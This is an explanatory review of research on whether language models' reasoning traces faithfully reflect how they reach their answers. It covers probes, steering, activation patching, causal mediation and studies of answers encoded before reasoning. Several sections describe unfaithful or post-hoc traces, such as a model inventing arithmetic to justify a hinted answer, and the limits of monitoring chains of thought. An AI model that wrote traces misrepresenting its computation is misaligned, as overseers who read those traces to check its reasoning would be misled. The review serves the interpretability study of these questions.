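# Shared internal representations linking reasoning traces and final answers in language models

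## How a language model writes its reasoning and its answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, many current models first write out their working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then state a final answer. The same network, with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), writes both, so whether the trace describes how the model reached the answer, as readers tend to assume, depends on what happens inside that network.

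### One problem, token by token

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A small arithmetic problem can show how one works: "Sam buys 4 packs of 6 pens and gives away 5. How many pens are left?"

The model receives the question as a string of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers typically a few thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model common in experiments, has 36 layers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

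A layer does two jobs. Attention brings in information from other positions: for each token it scores how relevant the earlier tokens are and takes a weighted mix of what they hold. It draws nothing from later tokens. A second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each position on its own. Neither block overwrites what it receives. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as a sum:

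state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream. The hidden state after any block is the token's original embedding plus everything the blocks so far have added. Because it is a sum, researchers can split a model's computation into contributions from individual parts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

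After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. In the pens example, it might write "4 × 6 =" one token at a time. At the equals sign, attention can draw on the 4 and the 6, and the likely next token is "24". The trace continues with "24 − 5 = 19" and ends. The model then writes "Answer:" and repeats "19".

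A language model uses the same mechanism to write its reasoning trace and its answer, but the two serve different purposes. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) note in *State over Tokens* that training shapes the answer for a reader to use, whereas the trace only has to help produce the answer.

### Two routes from question to answer

When the model is about to write the last "19", attention at that position can reach every earlier token in the question and the trace. The question can therefore influence the answer by two routes. In the direct route, the model attends to the hidden states of "4", "6" and "5" in the question, and its layers compute the result at that position. In the other, the model copies the "19" already written in the trace. Only the direct route is available without a trace. When there is a trace, the printed text looks the same whichever route produced the answer.

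*Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 study in which Dutta and colleagues found that a Llama-2 model processed problems in two ways at once. One set of computations worked toward an answer directly from the question, while another followed the written steps, with some attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) moving information along those steps. The two sets converged in later layers.

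A single run through the network, called a forward pass, has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result computed in a high layer can return to the lower layers only if the model writes it down as a token. Any sequence of dependent steps that is too long for one pass must therefore go through the reasoning trace.

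*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. The paper proves that replacing the trace with something that doesn't depend on its content limits any transformer to that ceiling, however it was trained. It also proves that the question and the finished trace must together make the answer readable in one forward pass, because the model produces its answer in one pass after the trace. Any serial computation too long for that pass must be done before the trace ends.

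Their experiments on competition mathematics are consistent with this. On the MATH-500 and AIME problem sets, open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy when the experimenters erased the trace. Shuffling the trace's tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it, but shuffling its sentences did no harm. The drop shows that the models relied on the content of their traces. Some single pass might still have done better than these models did without their traces, since nobody knows the ceiling for these benchmarks. The theorem does not show that a trace is needed for a problem as small as the one about pens. A few dozen layers may well be enough to compute 4 × 6 − 5, in which case a model can write a correct trace that it did not need.

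Filler tokens, such as rows of dots, can help a model on tasks within the limit set by the theorem, but they cannot raise that limit. A dot carries no result from the top layer back to the bottom, so adding dots lets the model compute more in parallel without making the computation deeper. Pan and colleagues report in their survey that some models solve complex problems after writing only filler, which seems to count against the importance of content. They take this to mean that extra tokens add depth, but that interpretation is hard to reconcile with the theorem.

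### What a trace token carries besides its word

When a language model adds a token, it reuses material derived from the hidden states of earlier tokens instead of recomputing the whole text. This material is stored for each layer in the key-value cache, which attention reads. After the model writes "24", that token enters the first layer as an embedding, and the model computes a hidden state for it at each layer with the question in context. The cache makes material from these states available to later tokens. It may include information that "24" does not express, such as the fact that 5 remains to be subtracted, or even a first estimate of 19.

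In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) limited five open models to the stored states of the most recent 512 tokens. They placed a secret code early in a text, added filler about trees and weather, and asked for the code at the end. With four options, guessing would score 25%. Just after the code's stored state became unreachable, the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored 32%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82%, and Muse Glimmer 30B scored 100%. The remaining tokens did not contain the code, so the models that succeeded must have recovered it from the hidden states stored for other words.

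In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) found something similar inside reasoning traces. They trained models to reason in blocks, summarise each block in a few lines, and then discard the block but keep the summary. With Qwen3-8B, they compared keeping the hidden states that the model had computed for the summaries with the full block in view against recomputing those states from the summary text alone. The summary text was the same in both cases, but accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems was 66.1% with the original states and 50.8% with the recomputed ones. The test has only 30 problems. Part of the drop may also be due to unfamiliarity, because the model had trained with the original kind of state.

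The same team also hid a random five-digit passcode in a block. A small classifier recovered the digits with 60 to 70% accuracy, against 10% for guessing, from the stored states of that block's summary, whose text had nothing to do with the passcode. Accuracy was 26.7% in Qwen3-8B from the next summary, which the model processed after the block was gone, and exactly at chance from a summary that came before the passcode. These results show that the stored states contain information beyond the summary's text, but not that the model uses it, and a random passcode is useless for solving the problem.

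When processing a later token, the model can read an earlier token's stored internal state only at that state's layer, and the information can then move only to higher layers. To process the information from the first layer again, the model has to write it out as a token.

### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

The first widely used reasoning traces came from prompting. Users added worked examples or an instruction to think step by step, and a model that had learned to continue human text wrote out steps similar to those a person would write. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a trace is ordinary output, subject to the same pressure to look helpful as anything else the model writes.

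Developers train current reasoning models specifically to write reasoning traces, largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes outputs with correct answers more likely. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, gives DeepSeek-R1 as its example of a model rewarded only for the end result, not for the intermediate steps.

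A formula shows how little this asks of the wording. Write *x* for the question, *z* for the trace and *y* for the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, express the model's chance of giving answer *y* as a sum over every trace it might write:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over all *z*

The reward depends only on the left-hand side, for the correct *y*. Two traces that lead to the right answer equally often earn the same average reward, even if one is in clear English and the other is gibberish. The last factor contains both *x* and *z*, which correspond to the two routes, and the reward does not distinguish between them.

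Sullivan and Koller then measure language drift as the statistical distance (the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence) between human language and the model's output. They prove that rewarding only the answer sets no upper limit on drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given traces, does set one. The proof does not show that drift will occur, but some has. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and when its developers penalised the mixing, readability improved but performance dropped. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 study by Jose in which leading models wrote illegible stretches within otherwise valid traces, and removing those stretches reduced performance considerably.

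The wording of a reasoning trace is under some constraint, though very little of it comes from the reward. Before any reinforcement learning, a model trains on an enormous amount of human text, and Korbak and colleagues think this leaves a strong tendency to use words in roughly their usual sense. They add that the same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training that makes answers look good can also change how traces look. This may make a trace more presentable without making it a better record of the model's reasoning.

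### Reasoning tokens as stored state

Levy and colleagues go further, arguing that reasoning tokens are best seen as the stored state of a computation and that reading them as a description of that computation is a mistake. Each forward pass applies the same function to the text so far and adds one token, so anything the next pass builds on must be recoverable from the text.

Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down intermediate results and leave out most of the mental work behind them. They might also use private abbreviations, and a visitor could easily misunderstand the board.

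The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a standard formula computes each one from those before it. A program that uses this formula to write them out in order needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but the written state is incomplete because the list does not show the formula. A different program could leave out even more by writing only every other number and computing the rest internally. A state can also be encoded. A program that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads would work just as well, but it would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who took these at face value would get every number wrong.

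Levy and colleagues argue that stored hidden states are consistent with the claim that only tokens carry information forward, because in ordinary generation the cache holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the full text. This is correct, and it is compatible with the passcode results, which depended on discarding part of the text. But it applies only to the text as a whole. The state stored at "24" reflects everything up to that point, so it can hold information that a reader cannot get from "24" alone.

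The examples show that a state can use a private code, but not that trained models use one. Levy and colleagues leave open whether training on human language inclines models to keep the human meanings. A model would have to learn a private code, and there is little reason to expect training to produce one where plain English works equally well. The argument is most convincing as a warning about what to infer from a trace. A trace can be readable, useful and consistent with the answer without being faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

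### Five tools for looking inside

Researchers cannot tell from the text which route a model took, so they study its hidden states directly. They rely mainly on five tools, each used to answer a different question.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states, such as whether the answer will be 19. Researchers can use it to test whether that information is readable at a given layer and token. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may not use information that a probe finds, and that a probe can miss information that is present.

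Steering changes the hidden states while the model runs. The researcher finds a direction *v*, often by subtracting the average state in one condition from the average in another, and replaces each state *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction has some causal influence on it, but other directions may too, and the model may not normally rely on this one.

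In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies hidden states from one run into the other. One input might have packs of 6 pens, for which the answer is 19, and the other packs of 7, for which the answer is 23. The researcher copies states from the second run into the first, at the question tokens and separately at the trace tokens, to see which states move the answer from 19 towards 23.

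Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by setting its output to zero or to an average value and measuring what the model can no longer do. A small effect is ambiguous because transformers often hold the same information in several places, so another component may compensate.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to work out what to look for in a model's hidden states. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train an SAE, a separate small network, to rewrite each hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as subtraction or doubt. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features may play no causal part in the model, so a researcher who finds a promising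 one still has to steer or ablate it to check whether it does.

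## What it means for reasoning and answer to share a representation

Researchers use "shared representation" for claims of very different strength, and evidence for a weak claim can easily be mistaken for evidence of a strong one.

### Four levels of sharing

The weakest claim is that the same weights produce both the reasoning trace and the final answer. This needs no test because it is true of any single model, even one that writes a careful trace and then gives a random number as its answer.

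A stronger claim is that the same variable, such as the final answer 19 in the pens problem, can be decoded from both the trace and the answer. To test this, a researcher trains one probe on hidden states at trace tokens and another on hidden states at answer tokens, then checks whether both predict the answer on new questions. Both probes could succeed even if the trace tokens encode 19 along one direction and the answer tokens encode it along another.

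A stronger claim is that the same direction or feature is active in both the reasoning trace and the answer. To test this, a researcher trains a probe on trace tokens and applies it, unchanged, to answer tokens. If it still beats a probe trained on shuffled labels, the trace and answer share a direction. Failure is harder to interpret, because hidden states at answer tokens may differ from those at trace tokens by a constant offset. This can shift the probe's scores across its threshold even when the direction is intact, and subtracting each group's average first removes the offset. The researcher can also run one sparse autoencoder on both sets of hidden states and compare the active features.

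The strongest claim is that the model causally uses the same feature in both the reasoning trace and the answer. To test this, one ablates the feature at the trace tokens to see whether the trace changes, then ablates it at the answer tokens with the trace held fixed to see whether the answer changes. Ablating random features of similar size serves as a control. A feature's activity is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that a high overlap in active features raised the chance of a large causal effect by only 8% over the baseline rate.

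Activation patching can show that a state from the trace is usable for answering. Mehrafarin and colleagues (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, stored the hidden states of a trace for a school maths problem and copied them, one at a time, into the last token of a prompt that asked only for the answer. Some of the copied states led to the correct answer even when the trace had ended in a wrong one, so the model had evidently failed to use the information when it wrote its own answer. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), contrasted the states that worked with those that didn't, and used the difference to rotate one hidden state in the answer-only prompt. This produced correct answers more often than the original traces had, with far fewer tokens. The result is good evidence that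 traces contain usable directions, but it does not show that the model normally relies on them.

### Mediator, common cause and proxy

Suppose a signal does appear in both the trace and the answer. There are three ways this could come about.

The trace may be a mediator, meaning that the question shapes the trace and the trace determines the answer. Changing the trace then changes the answer. The trace and the answer may instead have a common cause, such as an early internal guess of 19 that drives both. Changing the guess then changes both, but changing the trace alone doesn't change the answer. Finally, the signal may be a proxy that tracks the answer without helping to produce it. If most of the history questions in a test set have the answer "no", a direction that represents history will predict "no" quite well, but removing it won't change the answers. Probes that predict whether an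 answer is correct may also rely on a proxy.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, devised two tests to tell a mediator from a common cause. In one, they kept the instruction and corrupted the trace, for example by replacing its numbers with random digits. In the other, they kept the trace and altered the instruction, for example by adding a line that suggested a wrong answer. They call the structure a causal chain if only the trace affects the answer, a common cause if only the instruction does, a full connection if both do, and isolation if neither does.

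The structure can differ between tasks for the same model. When Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, corrupted GPT-4's traces, its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on three-digit multiplication but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on nine-digit addition. The misleading line cut its accuracy on addition to 82.6%. On the same addition problems, DeepSeek-R1 depended on both. Its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 27.8% with a corrupted trace and to 97.8% with the misleading line.

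| Structure | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | 20% | 3% |
| Full connection | 23% | 30% |
| Isolation | 27% | 3% |

These are shares of the model and task combinations that Fu and colleagues tested. The categories are cruder than they look, because they depend on statistical significance. DeepSeek-R1's 1.8-point drop counted as a causal link, whereas a 1.4-point drop for GPT-4 on another task did not, and Fu and colleagues say that real behaviour is most likely a mixture. The misleading line tests whether a hint affects the answer, not whether the model works directly from the question. A model could ignore the hint, compute 4 × 6 − 5 from the question, and still end up in the "causal chain" row because a corrupted trace changed its answer.

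A mediator and a common cause can coexist. An early guess can influence which steps the model writes, and the answer can depend on both the guess and the steps. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found signs of this in five small models on four yes-or-no tasks. Replacing the trace with three dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. But on one task, spotting anachronisms, a misleading trace changed more than half of every model's answers, even though the models could do the task without a trace.

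### Dividing an effect between two routes

When both routes are open, an experiment can test how much the answer depends on each. Suppose an experimenter has 100 pairs of questions, such as the pens problem with packs of 6 and the same problem with packs of 7. The model answers every question with a trace. The experimenter then reruns the first question in each pair and, just before the answer, replaces the hidden states of the question tokens, the trace tokens, or both with those stored from the second question's run.

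| Question's states | Trace | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 0 |
| original | swapped | 50 |
| swapped | original | 20 |
| swapped | swapped | 80 |

The total effect is 80. (The remaining 20 pairs might be ones where both questions have the same answer.) Swapping only the trace gives the effect through the trace, 50, and swapping only the question's states gives the direct effect, 20. That leaves 80 − 50 − 20 = 10, which is called the interaction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the general rule:

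total effect = effect through the mediator + direct effect + interaction

In the simplest case, the interaction is 10 answers that change only when both the question's states and the trace are swapped. One likely reason is redundancy, where the original answer survives as long as either source still supports it. An experimenter who corrupted only the trace would wrongly conclude that it had no part in those answers. The 10 is a net figure, so if either swap alone were enough to change 5 other answers, 15 would need both.

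The result also depends on where the experimenter starts. If both parts start out swapped, restoring the original trace reduces the number of changed answers from 80 to 20, so the trace seems to account for 60 answers instead of 50. The extra 10 is the interaction again. To see how much this matters in real models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by importance in both ways. When the inputs differed by a single word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For a name-completion task with less similar inputs, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. Swap results are therefore easiest to trust when the questions are closely matched.

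In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this experiment on text. They paired questions such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" with a variant about Neptune, and combined each question with the other's trace. On these general-knowledge questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 40.0 points when they swapped the trace and by 22.2 when they swapped the question. On school maths problems, it fell by 21.0 and 30.0 points. ChatGPT's accuracy on the same maths problems fell by 56.3 and 1.0 points, so it relied almost entirely on the trace.

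Swapping a trace's text tests something slightly different from swapping its hidden states. When the text is swapped, the model recomputes the trace's hidden states with the original question in context. When the hidden states are swapped, any information they hold beyond the words is transferred too, including information about the question they came from. *CASE* (2026), a method for making answers depend on the trace, has the same limitation. It stops answer tokens from attending to the instruction, but the trace's hidden states still contain information about the instruction. An effect "through the trace" may therefore be larger than the effect of the trace's words. Any such swap also disturbs the model, so *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) adds a placebo that patches the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the trace.

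### Faithfulness and consistency

A reasoning trace is consistent with the final answer if the two agree, which a reader can check by comparing them. Whether the trace is faithful depends on how the model computed the answer, which can't be determined from the text alone.

A trace can be consistent without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem along with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4, inventing some of the arithmetic. An analysis of the model's internals found that those steps had little influence on the answer, which came from the hint.

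The reverse is less common but possible. If the pens problem were multiple choice, with 19 as option A and 23 as option B, the model might work through its steps, arrive at 19 and then write "B" because it mixes up the letters. If editing the trace to end in 23 makes it write "A", the answer depended on the written result. The trace is a fair record of the work up to the mix-up, even though it contradicts the answer.

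Researchers disagree about how much a faithful trace must include. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* requires the steps to be sound, causally relevant and complete, where complete means that they disclose the causes that matter. Soundness seems wrong as a requirement for faithfulness, since an accurate record of bad reasoning would fail it. The more serious disagreement is about completeness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any verbal account of a transformer's computation must leave most of it out, so a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They gave models hints attributed to a Stanford professor and found that traces that never mentioned the hint still carried part of its effect on the answer.

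That result shows that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the trace, but this is a weaker property than faithfulness. A trace can mediate an answer and still mislead its reader, as the programs that added 10 to every number would. Experiments on hidden states have the same limitation. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) could flip the answers of three small DeepSeek-R1 models by changing the states of key reasoning tokens. This shows that the answer depended on those states, but not that the words at those tokens described what the states were doing.

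### From "the answer is decodable" to "the model has decided"

Many claims about what a model knows before it finishes reasoning start from a successful probe. The argument usually runs like this:

1. A probe predicts the final answer from a hidden state partway through, or before, the reasoning.
2. It can do this because the state already contains the answer.
3. The model uses that part of the state to produce its answer.
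4. Nothing in the remaining reasoning would change the answer.
5. So the model has decided.

A probe's accuracy needs a baseline. If 70% of the answers are "no", a probe that is right 70% of the time does no better than always answering "no". A probe might also have memorised its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same kind of probe on random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the random one has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the representation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity, but that it is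 less clear how to apply the method to properties of whole sentences.

The main difficulty is that a probe can predict an answer the model's state doesn't contain, by solving the problem itself. If a state holds 4, 6 and 5, a powerful enough probe could learn to compute 19 from them before the model has. Random labels don't rule this out, because a probe that has learned arithmetic would fail on them and so look selective. Keeping the probe simple helps, as does training an identical one on the model's input embeddings, which contain the question but none of the model's work on it. Another check is to test the probe on questions the model gets wrong. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, did this for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. On the 102 it answered incorrectly, their probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct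 one 11.5%. A probe that was solving the questions should have predicted the correct answer more often than the model's.

The probe may instead pick up the topic, or how likely an answer seems before considering the details. For example, a statement about sport might sound implausible because of its style. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a test before, handles a similar problem by comparing the probe with the strongest classifier based on surface differences alone. For answers, the probe would have to beat a classifier that uses only topic, length and wording. Balancing the answers within each topic also helps.

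Han and colleagues also suggest that the probe may detect the word the model is about to write. Models often name several candidate answers while reasoning before settling on one. In a synthetic puzzle, the team took hidden states from Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate, when the right one had not yet appeared. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate named and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. The final answer became easy to read from the hidden states only when the model was about to write it, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens beforehand to 85.7% one token beforehand.

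The low score for the final answer could have meant that the probe was too weak. To check this, the team added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the hidden states. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7%. The probe could therefore detect an answer encoded this way, but the model might encode answers differently.

This objection does not apply to every result. With Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, the same team found the final answer much easier to read than the next option mentioned (62.8 versus 23.0 percentage points above the baseline). The final answer was readable at 40.2 points above the baseline even before any option had appeared in the trace. The model, task, probe and choice of tokens all differed from the puzzle experiment, and nobody has yet determined which of these differences reversed the result. The practical remedy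 is to train a probe for the next mention alongside the one for the answer, at the same tokens.

Showing that the model uses this part of its state requires an intervention, such as steering along the probe's direction. The natural control is to steer equally hard in an unrelated direction, because any large disturbance can break a model's reasoning and leave it guessing, which would flip about half the answers on a yes-or-no task. Cox and colleagues included this control and found that the probe's direction had the larger effect. But they steered at every token the model wrote, including the answer itself, so they may have changed the printed answer directly without altering any earlier belief. Stopping the steering just before the answer would distinguish these two effects. They also suggest that their probes detect general concepts such as "impossible", which imply an answer in context,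 rather than a stored "my answer is A".

Finally, a model can hold an answer, use it, and still change it. On the anachronism task, Cox and colleagues' probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly before any reasoning, with an AUC of at least 0.988 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet on the same task, a misleading trace overturned more than half of each model's correct answers. A model rarely writes such a trace unprompted, so its early answer usually survives, but it could have changed. To show that an answer is already decided, a researcher would have to vary the reasoning that follows and find that the answer stays the same.

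## Answers encoded before the reasoning begins

Some questions are easy enough for a model to answer without a reasoning trace. If it writes one anyway, its internal state at the last token of the prompt may already encode an answer. Researchers call that answer pre-committed if this state determines it. The most detailed search for such answers is Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso's *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026), previously titled *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion.

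### A probe at the last token of the prompt

All four of their tasks ask yes-or-no questions. The model judges whether a sentence contains an anachronism (a man at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether a statement follows from a few facts about order, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, or whether an action is socially acceptable. Each prompt includes four worked examples and ends with "Let's think step by step:". For 500 training questions per task, the team recorded the hidden state at that last colon, let the model write its trace and answer, and sorted the recorded states by the answer that followed. The probe is the difference between two averages:

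*w* = mean state before a "yes" − mean state before a "no"

The probe scores a new question by the cosine similarity between the question's hidden state and *w*. A higher score predicts "yes". Training the probe only involves averaging, so it has little capacity to work out the answer itself.

They measure the probe's success by AUC, the area under the curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model went on to answer "yes" than to a random question it went on to answer "no". Unlike accuracy, AUC does not reward a probe for always predicting the more common answer.

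The table below gives ranges across the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average. The last two columns show how often a correct answer changed when the team removed the trace or replaced it with a misleading one.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gain from trace (points) | Changed, trace removed | Changed, misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgements | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
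| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On social judgements, the probe could predict the answer before the trace began. This is unsurprising, because the models did about as well without a trace as with one. The probe did much worse on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues conclude that the models compute those answers while writing the trace. They add that the probe generally does worse on tasks where the trace helps more.

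How much a trace helps is only loosely related to how readable the answer is beforehand. Traces helped almost as much on sport as on deduction, yet the answers about sport were much easier to read early. Within deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its trace (24 points) and also had the most readable early answer. One possible reason is that the deduction questions vary a lot in difficulty. In one, the premises include the statement that limes are the cheapest fruit, and the model has to judge whether they are. A capable model could work out answers like that at once and still need the trace for other questions.

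The team also passed each probe direction through the model's output layer to see which words it favoured. Many were meaningless fragments, but for social judgements the "no" end included "unacceptable", "inappropriate" and "prohibited". A model may well represent an action as unacceptable while processing the sentence that describes it. If so, the early "answer" on this task is part of understanding the question, and calling it a "decision" overstates it.

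### Removing the trace and replacing it

For each model and task, the removal and replacement tests both began with 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In the removal test, the experimenters put three dots where the trace had been and made the model answer immediately. In the replacement test, they had GPT-5 edit the model's own trace as little as possible to make it imply the opposite answer without stating it.

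On anachronisms, removing the trace changed at most 14% of any model's answers, but a misleading trace changed at least 52%. These results are compatible because removing the trace leaves nothing to oppose the early answer. A misleading trace adds false evidence, such as a claim that iPhones were in use in 1945, and the model often accepts it. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as held "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it.

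The removal test is also less informative than it looks. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will repeat its earlier answer half the time, so if 20% of answers change, as many as 40% may have become guesses. The dots themselves can also change answers. Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers about sport when given the dots, about the rate expected from random guessing, even though it scored 77.8% on that task when the prompt asked for a direct answer. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the same task, the dots changed 32% of answers, while a misleading trace changed 16%. In cases like these, the odd format probably explains more of the change than the loss of the reasoning does.

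### Pushing the model towards the opposite answer

An answer that a probe can read early could correlate with the final answer without causing it, so Cox and colleagues steered the models along *w*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer by adding α*w* at every token after the prompt, at the layer where the probe worked best. They raised α in steps of 2 until it reached 20 or the model stopped producing readable answers. Steering flipped the answer in more than half of cases. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*. These pushes flipped fewer answers in every model and task, levelling off near 50%. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes disturbed them less.

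The team then had GPT-5-mini classify the traces that led to flipped answers. They were interested in two kinds of failure:

- In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the wrong answer. Asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a steered Qwen model equated it with whistleblowing, called it commendable and answered "yes".
- In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. A steered Gemma model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

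Both occurred, but most often the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them either. The team classified a random sample of 200 flipped answers twice to check the judge's consistency, and the two rounds agreed on 81.5% of labels. In the first round, it found 47 cases of confabulation, 40 of non-entailment and 108 with both faults. It labelled the other five sound, presumably by mistake. Traces with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so many of the flips look like a general breakdown in reasoning.

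Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is evidence against a breakdown, because choosing a falsehood that makes the wrong answer look supported takes intact reasoning. This seems right for the coherent cases, but it doesn't follow that the model picked an answer first and then defended it. If *w* represents approval, adding it would make the model describe telling on people favourably, and the model would then infer "yes" from that description as it normally would.

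### What would isolate the earlier state

A more basic limitation is that Cox and colleagues estimated *w* from the last token of the prompt but added it only at later tokens. The early state stayed in the cache unaltered, presumably still encoding the original answer, while the steering pushed every later token toward the opposite answer. The flips therefore show that *w* can influence an answer, but not that the state before the reasoning determined the original one.

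Non-entailment, in which steering changes the conclusion but the premises stay correct, does not settle whether the answer can bypass the reasoning trace. Cox and colleagues take it as a sign that it can, but they acknowledge that steering the answer token directly would produce the same pattern. Stopping the steering just before the answer would rule that out, but the whole trace would still be steered.

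To test whether the model's state before reasoning affects its final answer, a researcher would have to intervene on that state alone. They could steer only at the last token of the prompt, or patch in the state from a closely matched question with the opposite answer. If the final answer flips, the early state has a causal effect on it.

Two further runs could then show which route the effect took:

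1. Give the unaltered model the trace that it wrote after the change. If it still gives the flipped answer, the words of the trace are enough to carry the effect.
2. Keep the altered early state but force the model to reproduce its original trace. If the answer flips anyway, the effect reached it through stored hidden states, because the words have not changed.

Two other studies come closer to this design. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares steering while the model processes the prompt with steering while it writes, and measures whether the model asks the user or acts on its own. Steering only during the prompt reduced asking by 0.64 standard deviations, while steering only during writing had no detectable effect. This is reasonable evidence that the prompt's hidden states set this tendency. But steering every prompt token could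 also change how the model interprets the request, and the study measured a general tendency to act rather than the answer to a particular question.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that brief steering at the start, sometimes at a single token, often has much of the effect of steering throughout. Brief steering could also change the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning. The experiments do not show whether the effect persists through a lasting internal state or through the tokens the model wrote, but the two runs described above would.

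### Decisions to use a tool

The evidence so far comes from ordinary instruction-tuned models answering simple questions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained linear probes to predict this decision from the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using requests from two datasets, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probe's AUC was above 0.90 for both models on both datasets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

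Some of the probe's AUC may come from information in the prompt rather than from a decision by the model. Each request comes with a list of available tools. In When2Call this list can be empty, and in BFCL many of the "no tool" cases are requests that none of the listed tools fit. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting that the tools are missing or unsuitable. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the prompt text would show how much of the AUC comes from such cues.

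The steering results are stronger evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a direction as Cox and colleagues did, by subtracting the average state before one action from the average before the other. Steering along this direction at the highest strength they used flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of requests and which action they steered toward. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model.

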